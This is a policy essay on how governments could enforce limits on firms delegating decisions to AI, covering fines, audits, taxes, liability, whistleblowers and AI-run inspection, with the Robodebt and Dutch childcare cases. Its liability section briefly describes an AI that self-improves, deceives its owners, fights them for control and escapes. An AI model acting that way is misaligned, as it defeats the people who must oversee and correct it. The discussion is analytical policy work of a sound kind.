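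The fifth study was a randomised trial with people who had not paid court-ordered fines. The threat of a short, imminent and almost certain jail term persuaded many of them to pay. Nagin concludes that a punishment must hurt, but that making an already severe one harsher achieves little. He also thinks that being caught is itself harmful, because an arrested person may lose friends, family support and social standing. A published finding that a supermarket had secretly let AI reject job applicants might similarly harm it more than the fine.

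The speed of punishment also seems to matter. A review by the research company NSI (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first for deterrence, its speed second and its severity last. An inspectorate that checked a firm's software logs within weeks could therefore deter more than one that imposed a larger fine years later.

This research is mostly about people who commit street crime. Firms have lawyers and accountants, so they may calculate more carefully and come closer to Becker's model. They may also be better informed. *Arrested Development*, a criminology paper on whether policy can change people's beliefs about the risk of punishment, points out that several earlier studies found no relation between those beliefs and the actual risk. By contrast, Taxgirl writes that taxpayers and their advisers had noticed the disruption at the IRS before the official watchdog quantified it. An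 inspectorate could make the risk of inspection harder to overlook by writing to firms directly, as the Danish tax authority did to taxpayers.

### Firms that cannot pay

Even a firm that calculates perfectly will ignore any part of a fine that exceeds its assets, because it cannot lose more than it owns. A firm worth $5 million loses $5 million whether the fine is $5 million or $100 million. If it would gain $1 million by cheating, it will obey only if the chance of detection is above 20%. In general, when a firm's assets *A* are smaller than the fine, the chance of detection *p* must exceed *g*/*A* to deter it, where *g* is its gain from cheating. A rich company could exploit this by moving the forbidden work into a subsidiary that owns almost nothing, unless the law made the parent company pay.

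Fines in proportion to turnover matter to large firms without bankrupting small ones. For the most serious breaches of the GDPR, European authorities can fine a company up to 4% of its annual worldwide turnover, or €20 million if that is more. For a company with a turnover of $1 billion, the maximum is $40 million. At a 1% risk of detection, the expected fine is at most $400,000, so a $1 million gain would still be worth the risk. To match that gain, the enforcer would have to raise the chance of detection to 2.5% or the maximum fine to 10% of turnover.

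Turnover is also only a rough guide to what a company can afford. A fine of 4% of annual turnover equals two years' profit for a supermarket that makes two cents of profit on each dollar of sales, but less than two months' profit for a software company that makes thirty cents.

Another remedy is to make a named officer personally liable. The law could require each firm to appoint a director who signs a yearly statement that people made the decisions reserved for them. The company could not serve a prison sentence for the director, so the director would have a reason to ask awkward questions before signing. The danger is that a firm might use a junior manager who can't stop the practice as a scapegoat, so the law would have to hold responsible whoever had the power to stop it.

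Personal liability matters most for public bodies. If the inspectorate fines a benefits agency, taxpayers' money moves from one government account to another, and the people who approved the claims system lose nothing. A court could also cancel the unlawful decisions, and the agency would then have to decide those claims again.

Nagin's evidence favours giving an officer a short prison sentence that is likely to be imposed, rather than threatening a long one that is unlikely. The 20-year maximum in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would probably deter little more than a much shorter term would, unless the government also became good at finding violations.

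### Mistakes, juries and small violations

Large penalties do the most damage when inspectors are wrong. If inspectors audit 20,000 firms and wrongly find a violation at one in 200 innocent ones, they will fine about 100 innocent firms $100 million each. As with AI detectors, once violations become rare, most of the firms fined will be innocent.

Firms would respond by avoiding uses of AI that come close to breaking the law. A hospital that could lose $100 million over a badly documented decision might stop using AI even where the law allows it. The law could reserve the largest penalties for firms that deliberately hid their violations, and give other firms a warning and time to correct the fault. But intent is hard to prove, so inspectors would catch fewer deliberate violators, and *p* would fall.

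Rare punishment is also unequal. At a 1% risk, one violator pays $100 million for something 99 others did unpunished. Becker allows that society may count this inequality as a harm in itself. One of his measures of it is the standard deviation of the punishment divided by its average, which equals √((1 − *p*)/*p*), where *p* is the chance of being punished. It is 1 when half of violators are punished, about 10 when 1% are, and about 58 at the 0.03% risk in the first illustration.

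Becker notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high, and that eighteenth-century English courts seldom carried out the legal penalty of death for lesser crimes. During Prohibition, American prosecutors likewise kept offering light penalties after Congress raised the maximum. If raising a fine from $10 million to $100 million cuts the conviction rate from 80% to 20%, the expected penalty becomes only two and a half times as high, and most of the violators inspectors catch go free.

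Imposing the same huge penalty for every violation also gives a violator no reason to stop at a small one. Suppose a manager lets AI reject ten applicants and then learns that this was illegal. If the fine is $100 million for any violation, the firm faces the same fine if it lets AI reject ten thousand more. It may even have a reason to delete the logs, since destroying evidence lowers the chance of a fine and cannot increase its size. Penalties should therefore rise with the number of decisions, with an extra penalty for destroying records. Fines for small violations would then be modest, and they would deter firms only if inspectors found small violations fairly often.

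Leniency for firms that report themselves would encourage early correction. Suppose a firm that confesses pays a reduced penalty *L*. A firm that has already cheated will confess if *L* is less than *pF*, the penalty it expects if it keeps quiet. But *L* must also be more than *g*, the firm's gain from cheating, or a firm could profit by cheating, confessing and paying *L*. Both conditions can hold only if *pF* is already greater than *g*. Leniency therefore cannot make up for audits that are too weak to deter cheating, although it can save inspectors a lot of work when audits do deter it.

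Leniency should do better than this in two situations. The first is when a firm broke the rule by accident. It never weighed the gain against the penalty, so the law can forgive most of the fine without encouraging others to break the rule. The second is when a firm's risk of being caught suddenly rises, for example because an employee threatens to go to the inspectorate. Competition authorities create the same pressure by giving the best terms to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess, so that each member fears the others. A software company and a customer that broke the rule together would have similar reasons to distrust each other, while a firm that ran its own model would only have to worry about its staff reporting it.

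### Choosing whom to audit

When any firm could face a $100 million fine, an official who chooses which 20,000 out of a million to audit has power over all of them. An audit takes up even an innocent firm's time and leaves it with legal fees, so the threat of one could silence a company that criticised the government.

Audit selection can be lopsided without any political motive. The IRS uses random sampling and computer screening, among other methods, and its figures for the 2021 tax year show who was audited.

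| Returns for 2021 | Share audited |
|---|---|
| All individuals | 0.3% |
| Individuals with income of $50,000 to $75,000 | 0.2% |
| Individuals claiming the earned income tax credit | 0.7% |
| Individuals with income of $10 million or more | 6.6% |
| Corporations with assets under $250,000 | 0.2% |
| Corporations with assets of $20 billion or more | 35.9% |

The earned income tax credit goes to people with low earnings. Claimants filed 20% of individual returns but received 44% of the audits. About 19% of their completed audits led to no change in tax, compared with about 9% of other individual audits. The IRS may still have had a practical reason to choose them, because it can audit simple claims cheaply by post. It conducted 81% of all its audits that way in fiscal 2025. An AI inspectorate would have the same incentive to audit small firms that use a standard hiring tool rather than banks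 with large legal departments.

Choosing firms by lottery removes most of this discretion. The inspectorate could hold the draw in public, so that anyone could check that it had not added a name. But a lottery wastes most visits on firms that comply. If 1% of firms cheat, 20,000 random audits reach only 200 of the 10,000 violators. If tips, supplier reports and past violations let inspectors pick a group in which 10% cheat, the same number of audits reaches 2,000 violators. Each violator's risk of being caught then rises from 1% to 10%, and the necessary penalty falls from $100 million to $10 million. However, targeting gives officials more power over whom they visit.

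An inspectorate could audit the largest banks and benefits agencies every year, choose some other firms by lottery, and target others for reasons that it records in writing and a court can review. The lottery would also let it estimate how common violations are, as the random audits did in Denmark. If the targeted firms break the rule no more often than firms drawn at random, officials should have to explain their choices.

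## Taxes, liability and disclosure in place of prohibition

Instead of banning delegation to AI and enforcing the ban with audits and fines, a government could change what firms gain from delegating. It could tax delegation until it is no longer profitable, make firms compensate the people it harms, or make them disclose it so that customers, employees and rivals can react. Nobody would need to monitor a firm that would lose money by delegating. But the government still has to measure something in order to tax it, and a court can order compensation only when someone has been harmed.

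### Taxing AI until people can compete

Kulveit and colleagues propose progressive taxes on the revenue that AI generates, with some of the money going to the public and some to subsidising human participation in key sectors. A government might, for example, pay part of a caseworker's wages so that her agency has less to gain by replacing her.

American politicians mostly want to tax AI for the revenue. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options ranging from a tax on data centres' electricity to a tax on layoffs. It notes that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, so the government would lose money if AI replaced workers. In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which would charge major AI companies 2% of the value of the tokens their models process or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever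 is more. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that these rates would rise with unemployment once it passed 5%, and the money would create jobs in fields such as construction and child care. Another bill would charge large data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

Taxes this small would hardly affect anyone's decision to delegate. In the earlier illustration, the computing for one benefit claim cost about a tenth of a cent, compared with $3 for six minutes of a caseworker's time. A 2% tax would add two thousandths of a cent, and the electricity tax would add even less. The founder of the search company DuckDuckGo has said his firm would willingly pay a 10% tax on its tokens, which suggests that even that rate would deter few businesses.

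To see what a tax would need to do, suppose that a chain of shops spends $10 million a year on its head office, including $4 million on staff who set prices, choose suppliers and pick job applicants. If AI takes over most of those decisions, the staff cost falls to $1.5 million and the chain pays $500,000 for AI. It now spends $8 million, 20% less than a rival that keeps its staff. The table shows four ways to close this $2 million gap.

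| Measure | Rate needed | What officials must measure | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI purchases | 400% | Suppliers' invoices | Run a downloaded model, or buy software with AI included in the price |
| Tax on AI-generated revenue | 10%, if officials credit AI with $20 million of sales | Which sales resulted from AI's decisions | Credit the sales to the staff |
| Wage subsidy | 80% | Payroll | Employ people who approve whatever AI recommends |
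| Tax on AI purchases and wage subsidy together | 100% and 60% | Invoices and payroll | Combine the methods above |

Invoices are easy to check, but a 400% tax would give firms a strong reason to avoid transactions that produce them. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026) describes the bill as taxing companies that develop a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) or sell access to one. A shop that ran a downloaded model for its own use would apparently owe nothing. To tax AI-generated revenue, officials would have to work out whether a person or an AI made each decision, as inspectors enforcing a ban would.

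The wage subsidy needs the least monitoring, since employers already report wages to the tax authority. It would also counteract a tax system that, according to Bill Gates, "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". But it would cost the government $3.2 million a year for each firm like this one that kept its staff, and it would reward firms for employing people whether or not those people made any decisions.

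Unlike a ban, a tax lets the most valuable delegation continue. In the two-firm table from the start, a firm that delegates lowers its rival's payoff by 6 points. A tax of 6 points, which economists call a Pigouvian tax, would make the firm pay for all of this harm. The firm gains only 2 points by delegating, so it would delegate only if AI also created more than 4 points of new value, which is exactly when delegation leaves the two firms better off in total. In practice nobody knows how many dollars of harm a delegated decision does, so a legislature would have to guess the rate and adjust it.

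A tax that removed only part of the advantage of cheating would still make a ban easier to enforce. In the market-share model, if the yearly advantage fell from 20% to 5%, inspectors would have to convert about 5% of violators each year instead of 17%.

Kulveit and colleagues also warn that redistribution could backfire. If a government taxes AI and distributes the money, its citizens depend on it for income, while it no longer depends on them for revenue. It would also lose revenue whenever firms put people back in charge, so its finance ministry would have a reason to want more delegation to AI. The government could reduce this conflict of interest by promising the revenue to a fund that pays citizens directly, but a later government could break the promise.

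Countries could agree on a common tax rate, and each could read the others' tax laws and published tax receipts. But a government that wanted its own firms to win could keep the rate unchanged and quietly stop auditing them.

### Making firms pay for harm

Liability needs even less routine monitoring, because nobody has to investigate until something goes wrong. The economist Robin Hanson, who fears what a global regulator of AI might become, wants a policy that would do a lot of good if AI is very dangerous and impose little burden if it is not. His *Foom Liability* addresses "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very rapidly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. No court could award damages after that, but Hanson expects many near misses for every such disaster. He would make owners pay so much for the near misses that they would also guard against the worst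 case.

His rule is strict liability, which means that the owner pays for the harm even if nobody can prove carelessness. The damages are *D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*, where *H* is the harm to the victims, and *M* and *F* are numbers that the legislature chooses, with *M* above 0 and *F* above 1. *N* counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- The AI was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
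- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owner for control of itself.
- It stole other people's property.

Suppose *M* is $10 million, *F* is 2 and the AI does $1 million of harm. The owner pays $11 million if none of the conditions are present, $352 million if five are, and about $2.8 billion if all eight are. Owners would have to carry insurance to cover these payments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting the development of superintelligence, said he could see this system helping if it were enforced worldwide. But worldwide enforcement, like a ban, would require every country to cooperate.

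In the online discussion of *Foom Liability*, one reader objected that liability is for harms, not risks, and that nobody had described a specific harm, short of extinction, that a person could sue over. Another replied that Hanson's near misses were meant to be such harms. An essay in Noema points out that an AI system could do more damage than its maker's assets and any plausible insurance policy could cover, and recommends punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a legal scholar, proposes letting people sue over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic".

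Hanson designed his formula for AI that rebels, but the benefits agency's claims system does what the ministry wants. It might meet "negligent owner monitoring" but few, if any, of his other seven conditions. An insurer would also have trouble pricing the loss of human influence, because nobody has ever filed a claim for it.

### Who answers for an AI agent?

Even a person with an obvious injury may not know whom to sue. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who asks an AI assistant to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can work out which one chose the illegal route.

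Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which AI systems would run and identifiable people would have to own. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Every official action would need a digital certificate unique to that A-corp, so a court could trace the action to the owners. Arbel and colleagues expect the AI managers to protect the A-corp's money and computing power because they need both to pursue their goals. Protecting these resources would give the managers a reason to obey the law.

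Certificates would help an inspector by recording what AI did and for whom. But an A-corp also delegates the running of a whole company to AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI's ability to own assets and participate in markets, while A-corps would give AI systems a convenient way to do both. A legislature could require the certificates without letting AI run a company.

Scholars have also proposed holding people responsible for their AI agents as employers are for their employees, an approach that the Institute for Law and AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* discusses. This would identify a defendant for most delegated decisions, since people know who runs the shops and the benefits agency.

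The main difficulty with liability is that the harm to each person can be tiny and hard to trace to one firm. Suppose one chain's AI pricing causes each of 300 million people a loss of influence that they would pay a hundredth of a cent to avoid. The total is $30,000, but no one will go to court over their own share. A group lawsuit could add up the shares, but its lawyers would still have to prove that this chain caused the loss, rather than the thousands of others doing the same.

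A legislature could avoid the need to prove harm by fixing a payment for each unlawful decision. Illinois does this for fingerprints and other biometric data, setting $1,000 for a negligent violation. At that rate, the 295 applicants whom the AI ranking eliminated could claim a total of $295,000. They would still have to discover that software had rejected them, and the law would have to define an unlawful decision. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, supports liability but objects to its use as an argument against regulation, because he thinks liability is pointless without suitable rules.

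### Registers and independent auditors

They could learn this from a public register in which each large employer and public agency would state which decisions it gives to AI, which system it uses and who can overrule that system. Employers should have to file an entry even if they use no AI, to avoid the gap in New York's hiring law. A false entry would be easier to punish than the delegation of decisions to AI, because an inspector would need to prove only that the firm had lied. A narrower American bill would make large employers and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, according to Osmonbekov.

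Registers would be worth having before anyone agrees on a limit. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments can neglect some risks if they demand too much evidence before regulating. A register would provide some of the missing data on how much influence people have lost to AI. It would reveal little about individuals as long as it listed systems, not conversations.

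Someone still has to check what companies disclose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts examine the leading AI developers, using confidential records and interviews with staff. The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information the company provides, and at the highest they could rule out serious deception by the company. It recommends the lowest level as a starting point for all leading developers and the second level as a near-term goal for those with the most advanced AI. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

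An auditor who relied on a benefits agency's own documents would probably approve a sham sign-off. A better auditor would watch caseworkers and insert test files. At an illustrative $20,000 each, yearly audits of this kind would cost $10 million a year for 500 large institutions and $20 billion for a million firms. Brundage and colleagues also want audit results to lapse when important facts change, so an agency that updates its software every month would need some continuous monitoring.

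A firm that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before auditors move to jobs in the industry, a body that audits the auditors, and new ways of paying auditors. To enforce a limit on delegation, the inspectorate could collect a fee from each firm and assign it an auditor.

### Paying people to inform

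Employees can expose a sham that an auditor would miss. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. From 2011 to September 2024 it awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. These payments show that insiders can provide evidence of serious fraud, although some of the fraud might have come to light anyway.

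The SEC also has to sort through many useless reports. In the year to September 2024 it received about 25,000 tips, more than half of them from two people, and made awards to 47 people. An AI inspectorate would need staff to read its tips and a rule against opening investigations based on unsupported ones.

Rewards work best against secrets that many people share. If each of 50 caseworkers has a 5% chance of reporting a sham within a year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one will report it is 92%. If only two people know, the chance is about 10%. Large firms and agencies would therefore struggle to hide a violation for long, but the owner of a small shop could run a private model without anyone else knowing. Public agencies would need a separate fund for rewards, since fining them only moves money between public accounts.

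American law on AI whistleblowers focuses on companies that build AI. California passed a law in September 2025 that protects employees who manage safety risks at leading developers if they report a catastrophic danger. It does not offer rewards, and it would not cover a caseworker who reported that nobody read the files. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which a group of U.S. senators introduced in May 2025, would protect workers who report AI security failures or violations of federal law. A limit on delegating work to AI would need its own protection for people in ordinary offices.

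Payments to informants can also damage a society. In 1736 the British Parliament tried to suppress cheap gin, partly by offering £5 to anyone whose information led to an unlicensed seller's conviction. Crowds attacked the informers, and Parliament repealed the law in 1743. If a government paid people to report private use of AI, anyone who shared a home with a user could profit from reading that person's messages. In an office, staff who distrust one another may stop discussing difficult cases, which would make human decisions worse.

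The law could limit this damage by offering rewards only for reports about firms and public bodies, not households. It could also punish people who lie in their reports and reduce the reward for anyone who let a violation grow to earn more. Legal protection without a reward carries less risk and may be enough where staff already dislike what their employer is doing.

### Keeping a promise while others keep theirs

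Cultural norms can restrain some uses of AI without a law. Kulveit and colleagues want norms that favour human influence. A bank, for example, could advertise that people decide all its loans. Norms cost little and don't intrude on anyone, but the firms most willing to ignore them gain the most from everyone else's restraint.

A conditional promise protects a firm better than an unconditional one, because the firm can drop it if its rivals cheat. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a version for AI laboratories in which one company stops its research on more capable AI and moves the staff to alignment and products, then resumes if the others do not follow. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone. But Irving also warns that the company would have to judge whether its rivals were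 responding, and that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence.

In the two-firm table, whether a firm gains by cheating depends on how quickly its rival notices. A firm that cheats gets 12 points a year instead of 10 until its rival notices, and 6 a year afterwards. If each firm values next year's points at a fraction *d* of this year's, and the rival takes *k* years to notice, a firm gains by cheating when 12(1 − *d*^*k*) + 6*d*^*k* is greater than 10, which simplifies to *d*^*k* < 1/3. The cheating must therefore stay hidden for more than ten years if *d* is 0.9, but only for about a year and a half if *d* is 0.5.

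On these numbers, patient firms could therefore keep a promise without much inspection. If one firm broke it, the other would notice its own losses at once, because its score would drop from 10 to 4. But it might not know whether its rival had delegated to AI or found a better supplier, and it could end a good agreement by mistake. A truthful register would help it tell the difference.

This arrangement fails with a thousand firms. If a single violation released everyone from the promise, the agreement would end almost immediately. If the promise held as long as 90% of firms complied, one more violation would rarely bring compliance below that threshold, so each firm would still gain by cheating. Competition law might also hinder the agreement, because it restricts what rivals can agree about how they run their businesses.

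Conditional promises suit a few large parties that can observe one another's actions, such as leading laboratories or states, and even some of those want a law to back up the promises. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in December 2026 for a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds better AI, while his company was already following its own 14-day version.

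### Where incentives run out

These measures are most likely to restrain large employers that buy AI from known suppliers and have many staff who could report them. Such firms can't easily hide their invoices or silence a whole department. Taxes and wage subsidies could also lead firms to keep employing people where AI saves only a little money, and registers would expose honest mistakes.

Small firms with private models would escape most taxes and have few insiders to report them. A firm that gained enough from delegating decisions to AI would pay the tax and carry on, which is acceptable for pricing groceries but not for decisions that the law reserves to people whatever the cost. A ministry that wants an obedient claims system would be even harder to restrain, because it does not compete for customers and fines have little effect on it. For decisions reserved to people, a government would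 still need a ban and inspectors who could find out whether a person had made them.

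## Using AI systems to police the use of AI

People could read the logs, drafts and messages of a few hundred large institutions, but not those of a million firms, so an enforcer would be tempted to use AI to read them.

Human inspectors struggle to enforce even simple rules. Fresno, California, lets residents water their gardens on only three nights a week in summer. In 2016 it had five part-time inspectors, who issued 3,113 fines, according to *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*. In a later trial, economists used smart meters to detect violations automatically at randomly chosen homes. The share of households fined rose from 0.1% to 14% and violations fell by 17%, but complaints rose about twelvefold and the city cancelled the scheme.

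AI systems also act faster than inspectors can follow. Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* reports that the share of AI agents' tools that edit files, run code or move money rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

Automated checks can be thorough as well as fast. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 safeguards and has an 80% chance of noticing a fault in any safeguard inspected. The auditor has a 32% chance of catching a given fault in one audit and 69% over three. On the same assumptions, software that inspected all 20 would have an 80% chance in one audit and 99% over three.

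Many regulators have already started using AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024) cites a survey that found more than 1,200 current and planned uses in US federal agencies. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission uses AI to look for insider trading, and the Environmental Protection Agency is testing it as a way to choose which facilities to inspect.

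### A limit that depends on delegation

A limit on delegation might require people to make decisions such as which firms to investigate. If the inspectorate uses an AI system to make that decision for a million firms, it becomes one of the largest delegators in the country. The law must then either exempt the inspectorate's AI or have another system police it, and that second system also needs an exemption or a supervisor.

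An exemption would be easy to abuse. The benefits agency could rename its claims system "fraud prevention" and say that it was enforcing the law. A chain of supervisors avoids this loophole, but each supervisor adds cost and delay.

Delay matters because violators may be using AI too. Tallinn and Ngo, in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, argue that AI systems that act for people will stay trustworthy only if people continuously monitor and evaluate them. But they point out that an AI system that doesn't wait for human decisions is faster than a closely supervised competitor. An inspectorate that supervised its AI carefully could fall behind firms that did not, which would give its managers a reason to loosen supervision.

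### More cases without less harm

AI monitoring may not reduce violations even if it detects more of them. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models a regulator that commits to a detection technology and a firm that decides whether to break the rule. If the regulator catches and punishes the firm, the firm can stop or pay to redesign its conduct. If it redesigns, the regulator has to detect the new version from scratch.

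Because penalties are capped, the model has three possible equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour. The firm may obey from the start, break the rule until the regulator recognises the violation, or redesign after every penalty.

A simplified version with illustrative numbers shows when each of these outcomes occurs. Suppose a firm gains $100,000 a month by letting AI choose which applicants to interview. The fine is $500,000, and each new disguise for the practice costs $300,000. The firm might replace a ranking with scores, for example, then replace the scores with summaries that make some applicants sound weak. If inspectors take an average of *T* months to recognise each form, the firm gains $100,000 × *T* from it. Breaking the rule initially is profitable if this gain exceeds the fine, which happens when *T* is more than five. Redesigning is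 profitable only if the gain exceeds the fine plus the cost of the new disguise, which happens when *T* is more than eight.

| Average time to recognise a violation | What the firm does | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | Redesigns after every fine | 0.6 a year |
| 10 months | Redesigns after every fine | 1.2 a year |
| 7 months | Breaks the rule until caught, then stops | One in total |
| 4 months | Obeys from the start | None |

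If AI cuts the time per case from 20 months to 10, the inspectorate handles twice as many cases, but the firm still breaks the rule all year round. Jin and colleagues call this congestion. AI reduces harm only when the regulator invests enough to bring the time per case below a threshold, which is eight months in this example.

Firms can use AI to lower the threshold. If it cuts the cost of a new disguise from $300,000 to $60,000, redesigning pays whenever *T* is more than 5.6 months. An inspectorate that takes seven months to catch a firm, and could previously stop violations with one fine, would then have to keep catching the same firms indefinitely.

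Congestion gets worse when people have to review what the AI flags. Suppose an inspectorate can review 10,000 cases a year, and its AI flags 5,000 violators and 5,000 innocent firms. The staff can confirm all 5,000 violations. If a more sensitive AI flags 8,000 violators and 32,000 innocent firms, and the staff pick cases at random, they will confirm only about 2,000 violations because four in five cases are false alarms. Jin and colleagues conclude that when human review is scarce, the accuracy of the AI's flags matters as much as how intensively it looks for violations.

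These results are theoretical, and nobody knows how long an inspectorate would take to recognise a new form of delegation or how much a disguise would cost. But a simulation in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) is broadly consistent with them. A regulator that learned from experience reduced violations and consumer harm, but had to intervene more often. All 30 runs with this regulator ended in what the paper calls a "regulatory chase cycle".

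An inspectorate with a limited budget should therefore concentrate its AI on a few sectors, such as banks and public benefits, where it can get past the threshold. Spreading the same money over the whole economy could leave it below the threshold everywhere. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a companion law article, also stresses how quickly an agency learns new patterns of conduct, so human investigators who study the latest ways of hiding misconduct may be as valuable as more computing power.

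### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover overpaid social security benefits. The government had annual income figures from the tax office, but people on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight. From 2015, the scheme's software divided each person's annual income by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to prove that the report was correct or repay the alleged overpayment.

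Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then spent six months on benefits and truthfully reported no earnings. The software would assume A$1,000 of income in every fortnight of the year, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. Checks went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so many people would have needed old payslips to prove they had reported their income correctly.

According to *Accountability and justice*, the government raised about A$1.73 billion in debts against some 433,000 people. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Some people went without food, and some died by suicide.

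The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) recounts that officials received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that the cabinet committee approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging. After public criticism grew in 2016, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme and concluded in April 2017 that it was operating consistently with the law. The commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation and that another had misled colleagues preparing the cabinet proposal. It found that the other four people it investigated had not engaged in corruption.

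The scheme also continued despite numerous tribunal decisions against averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government stopped raising debts based only on averages in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the method were unlawful. It cancelled the debts in 2020. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a court approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people in June 2026, and that the scheme's total cost to the government passed A$2.4 billion. That is more than the total debts the scheme raised. The payments were due by the end of 2026, eleven years after the scheme began.

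### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to give applications for childcare allowance a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The model used Dutch citizenship as a factor in the score, which the national data protection authority later found to be unlawful and discriminatory. Officials could not see why the model had given a particular application a high score.

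Under a strict interpretation of the law, parents who made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature, could lose the whole allowance. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of one group of families in 2017, but the highest administrative court did not abandon the strict interpretation until 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The state has recognised about 40,000 parents as victims and was still assessing compensation claims in 2025.

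The risk model was only one cause. Officials also chose some groups of parents for investigation themselves, and the courts accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years. Better software would not have changed that rule. Robodebt's calculation needed no AI, and a more capable system with the same instructions could have sent the same demands faster. But automation made both mistakes much larger because it applied one faulty rule to every file. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Robodebt Royal Commission as saying that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did".

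### Where the chain of supervisors could end

Both scandals help to test the ways in which an AI inspectorate might avoid an endless chain of supervisors.

People can check a random sample of an AI inspectorate's judgements instead of all of them. Suppose the inspectorate makes 100 million judgements a year, a second system rechecks a random 1% of them, and people recheck a random 1% of those. People would then have 10,000 cases to check, or 200 each for 50 inspectors. If they find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.03%.

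But 0.03% of 100 million is still 30,000 wrong judgements a year. If most of them fall on one small group, as in the Netherlands, a sample of the whole population may include few or none of that group's members. Reviewers would need extra samples from groups that the AI might treat unfairly.

They would also need to check a sample of the people and firms that the AI rates as safe. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) warns that an inspector who trusts an algorithm and stops checking a firm that looks safe will not notice when the firm changes.

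A reviewer's presence also does not guarantee a real review, which is why Karanicolas calls the usual "human in the loop" unsatisfactory. The Dutch officials had a file and a high score but no explanation of the score, so they could easily have treated the score as evidence of fraud. People who review only a few cases may also get out of practice. *Queue & AI* (2026) notes that automation can increase demand for senior reviewers while changing how much they practice on cases without AI.

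Two agencies could use different AI systems to inspect the same cases, with each rewarded for finding errors in the other's work. People would need to settle only the disagreements, which would number 10,000 if the systems disagreed on 1% of a million cases.

The theory of inspection supports paying inspectors for results. Suppose a check costs an inspector $100 and a confirmed violation earns $2,000. Once fewer than 5% of firms cheat, the average check earns less than it costs, so the inspector checks less and cheating rises again. Raising the fine for cheating does not change this threshold, because the fine affects the firm's incentives, not the inspector's. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties". If AI cuts the cost of a check to $1, the threshold falls to 0.05%. The paper also says that a separately rewarded supervisor can make inspection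 more credible but creates an opportunity for collusion.

The bigger weakness is that the rivals may make the same mistakes. If three inspectors each miss 10% of violations independently, only 0.1% of violations will get past all three. If a shared fault causes 40% of each inspector's misses, at least 4% of violations will get past all three. The inspectors will agree on those cases, so no disagreement will prompt a person to check them. Only three companies make the strongest public models, so the inspectorate would have few independent systems to choose from.

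**Public audit.** An independent body could examine the AI inspectorate and publish its findings. Such an audit can fail, as it did in 2017 when the Ombudsman's conclusion helped Robodebt resume despite serious legal flaws. An auditor needs the power to get the software, its instructions and the government's legal advice, instead of relying on officials' descriptions. It also needs the power to suspend the system, because tribunals rejected Robodebt's averaging in individual cases without stopping it for everyone else. The Royal Commission recommended a national body to monitor and audit automated decisions in government.

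The law could limit what the AI inspectorate can do, so that its mistakes cause little harm even when no one is supervising it. The law might let the AI choose which files a person opens, but not impose a fine, keep a list of suspects or search for other offences. The permission could expire after two years unless the legislature renewed it.

This would have helped in Australia, where the software's calculation could lead to a demand for money without an official examining the case. It would have helped less in the Netherlands, where the model mainly chose files for people to examine. A narrow mandate therefore has to cover both what an AI system may do and what officials may do with its output.

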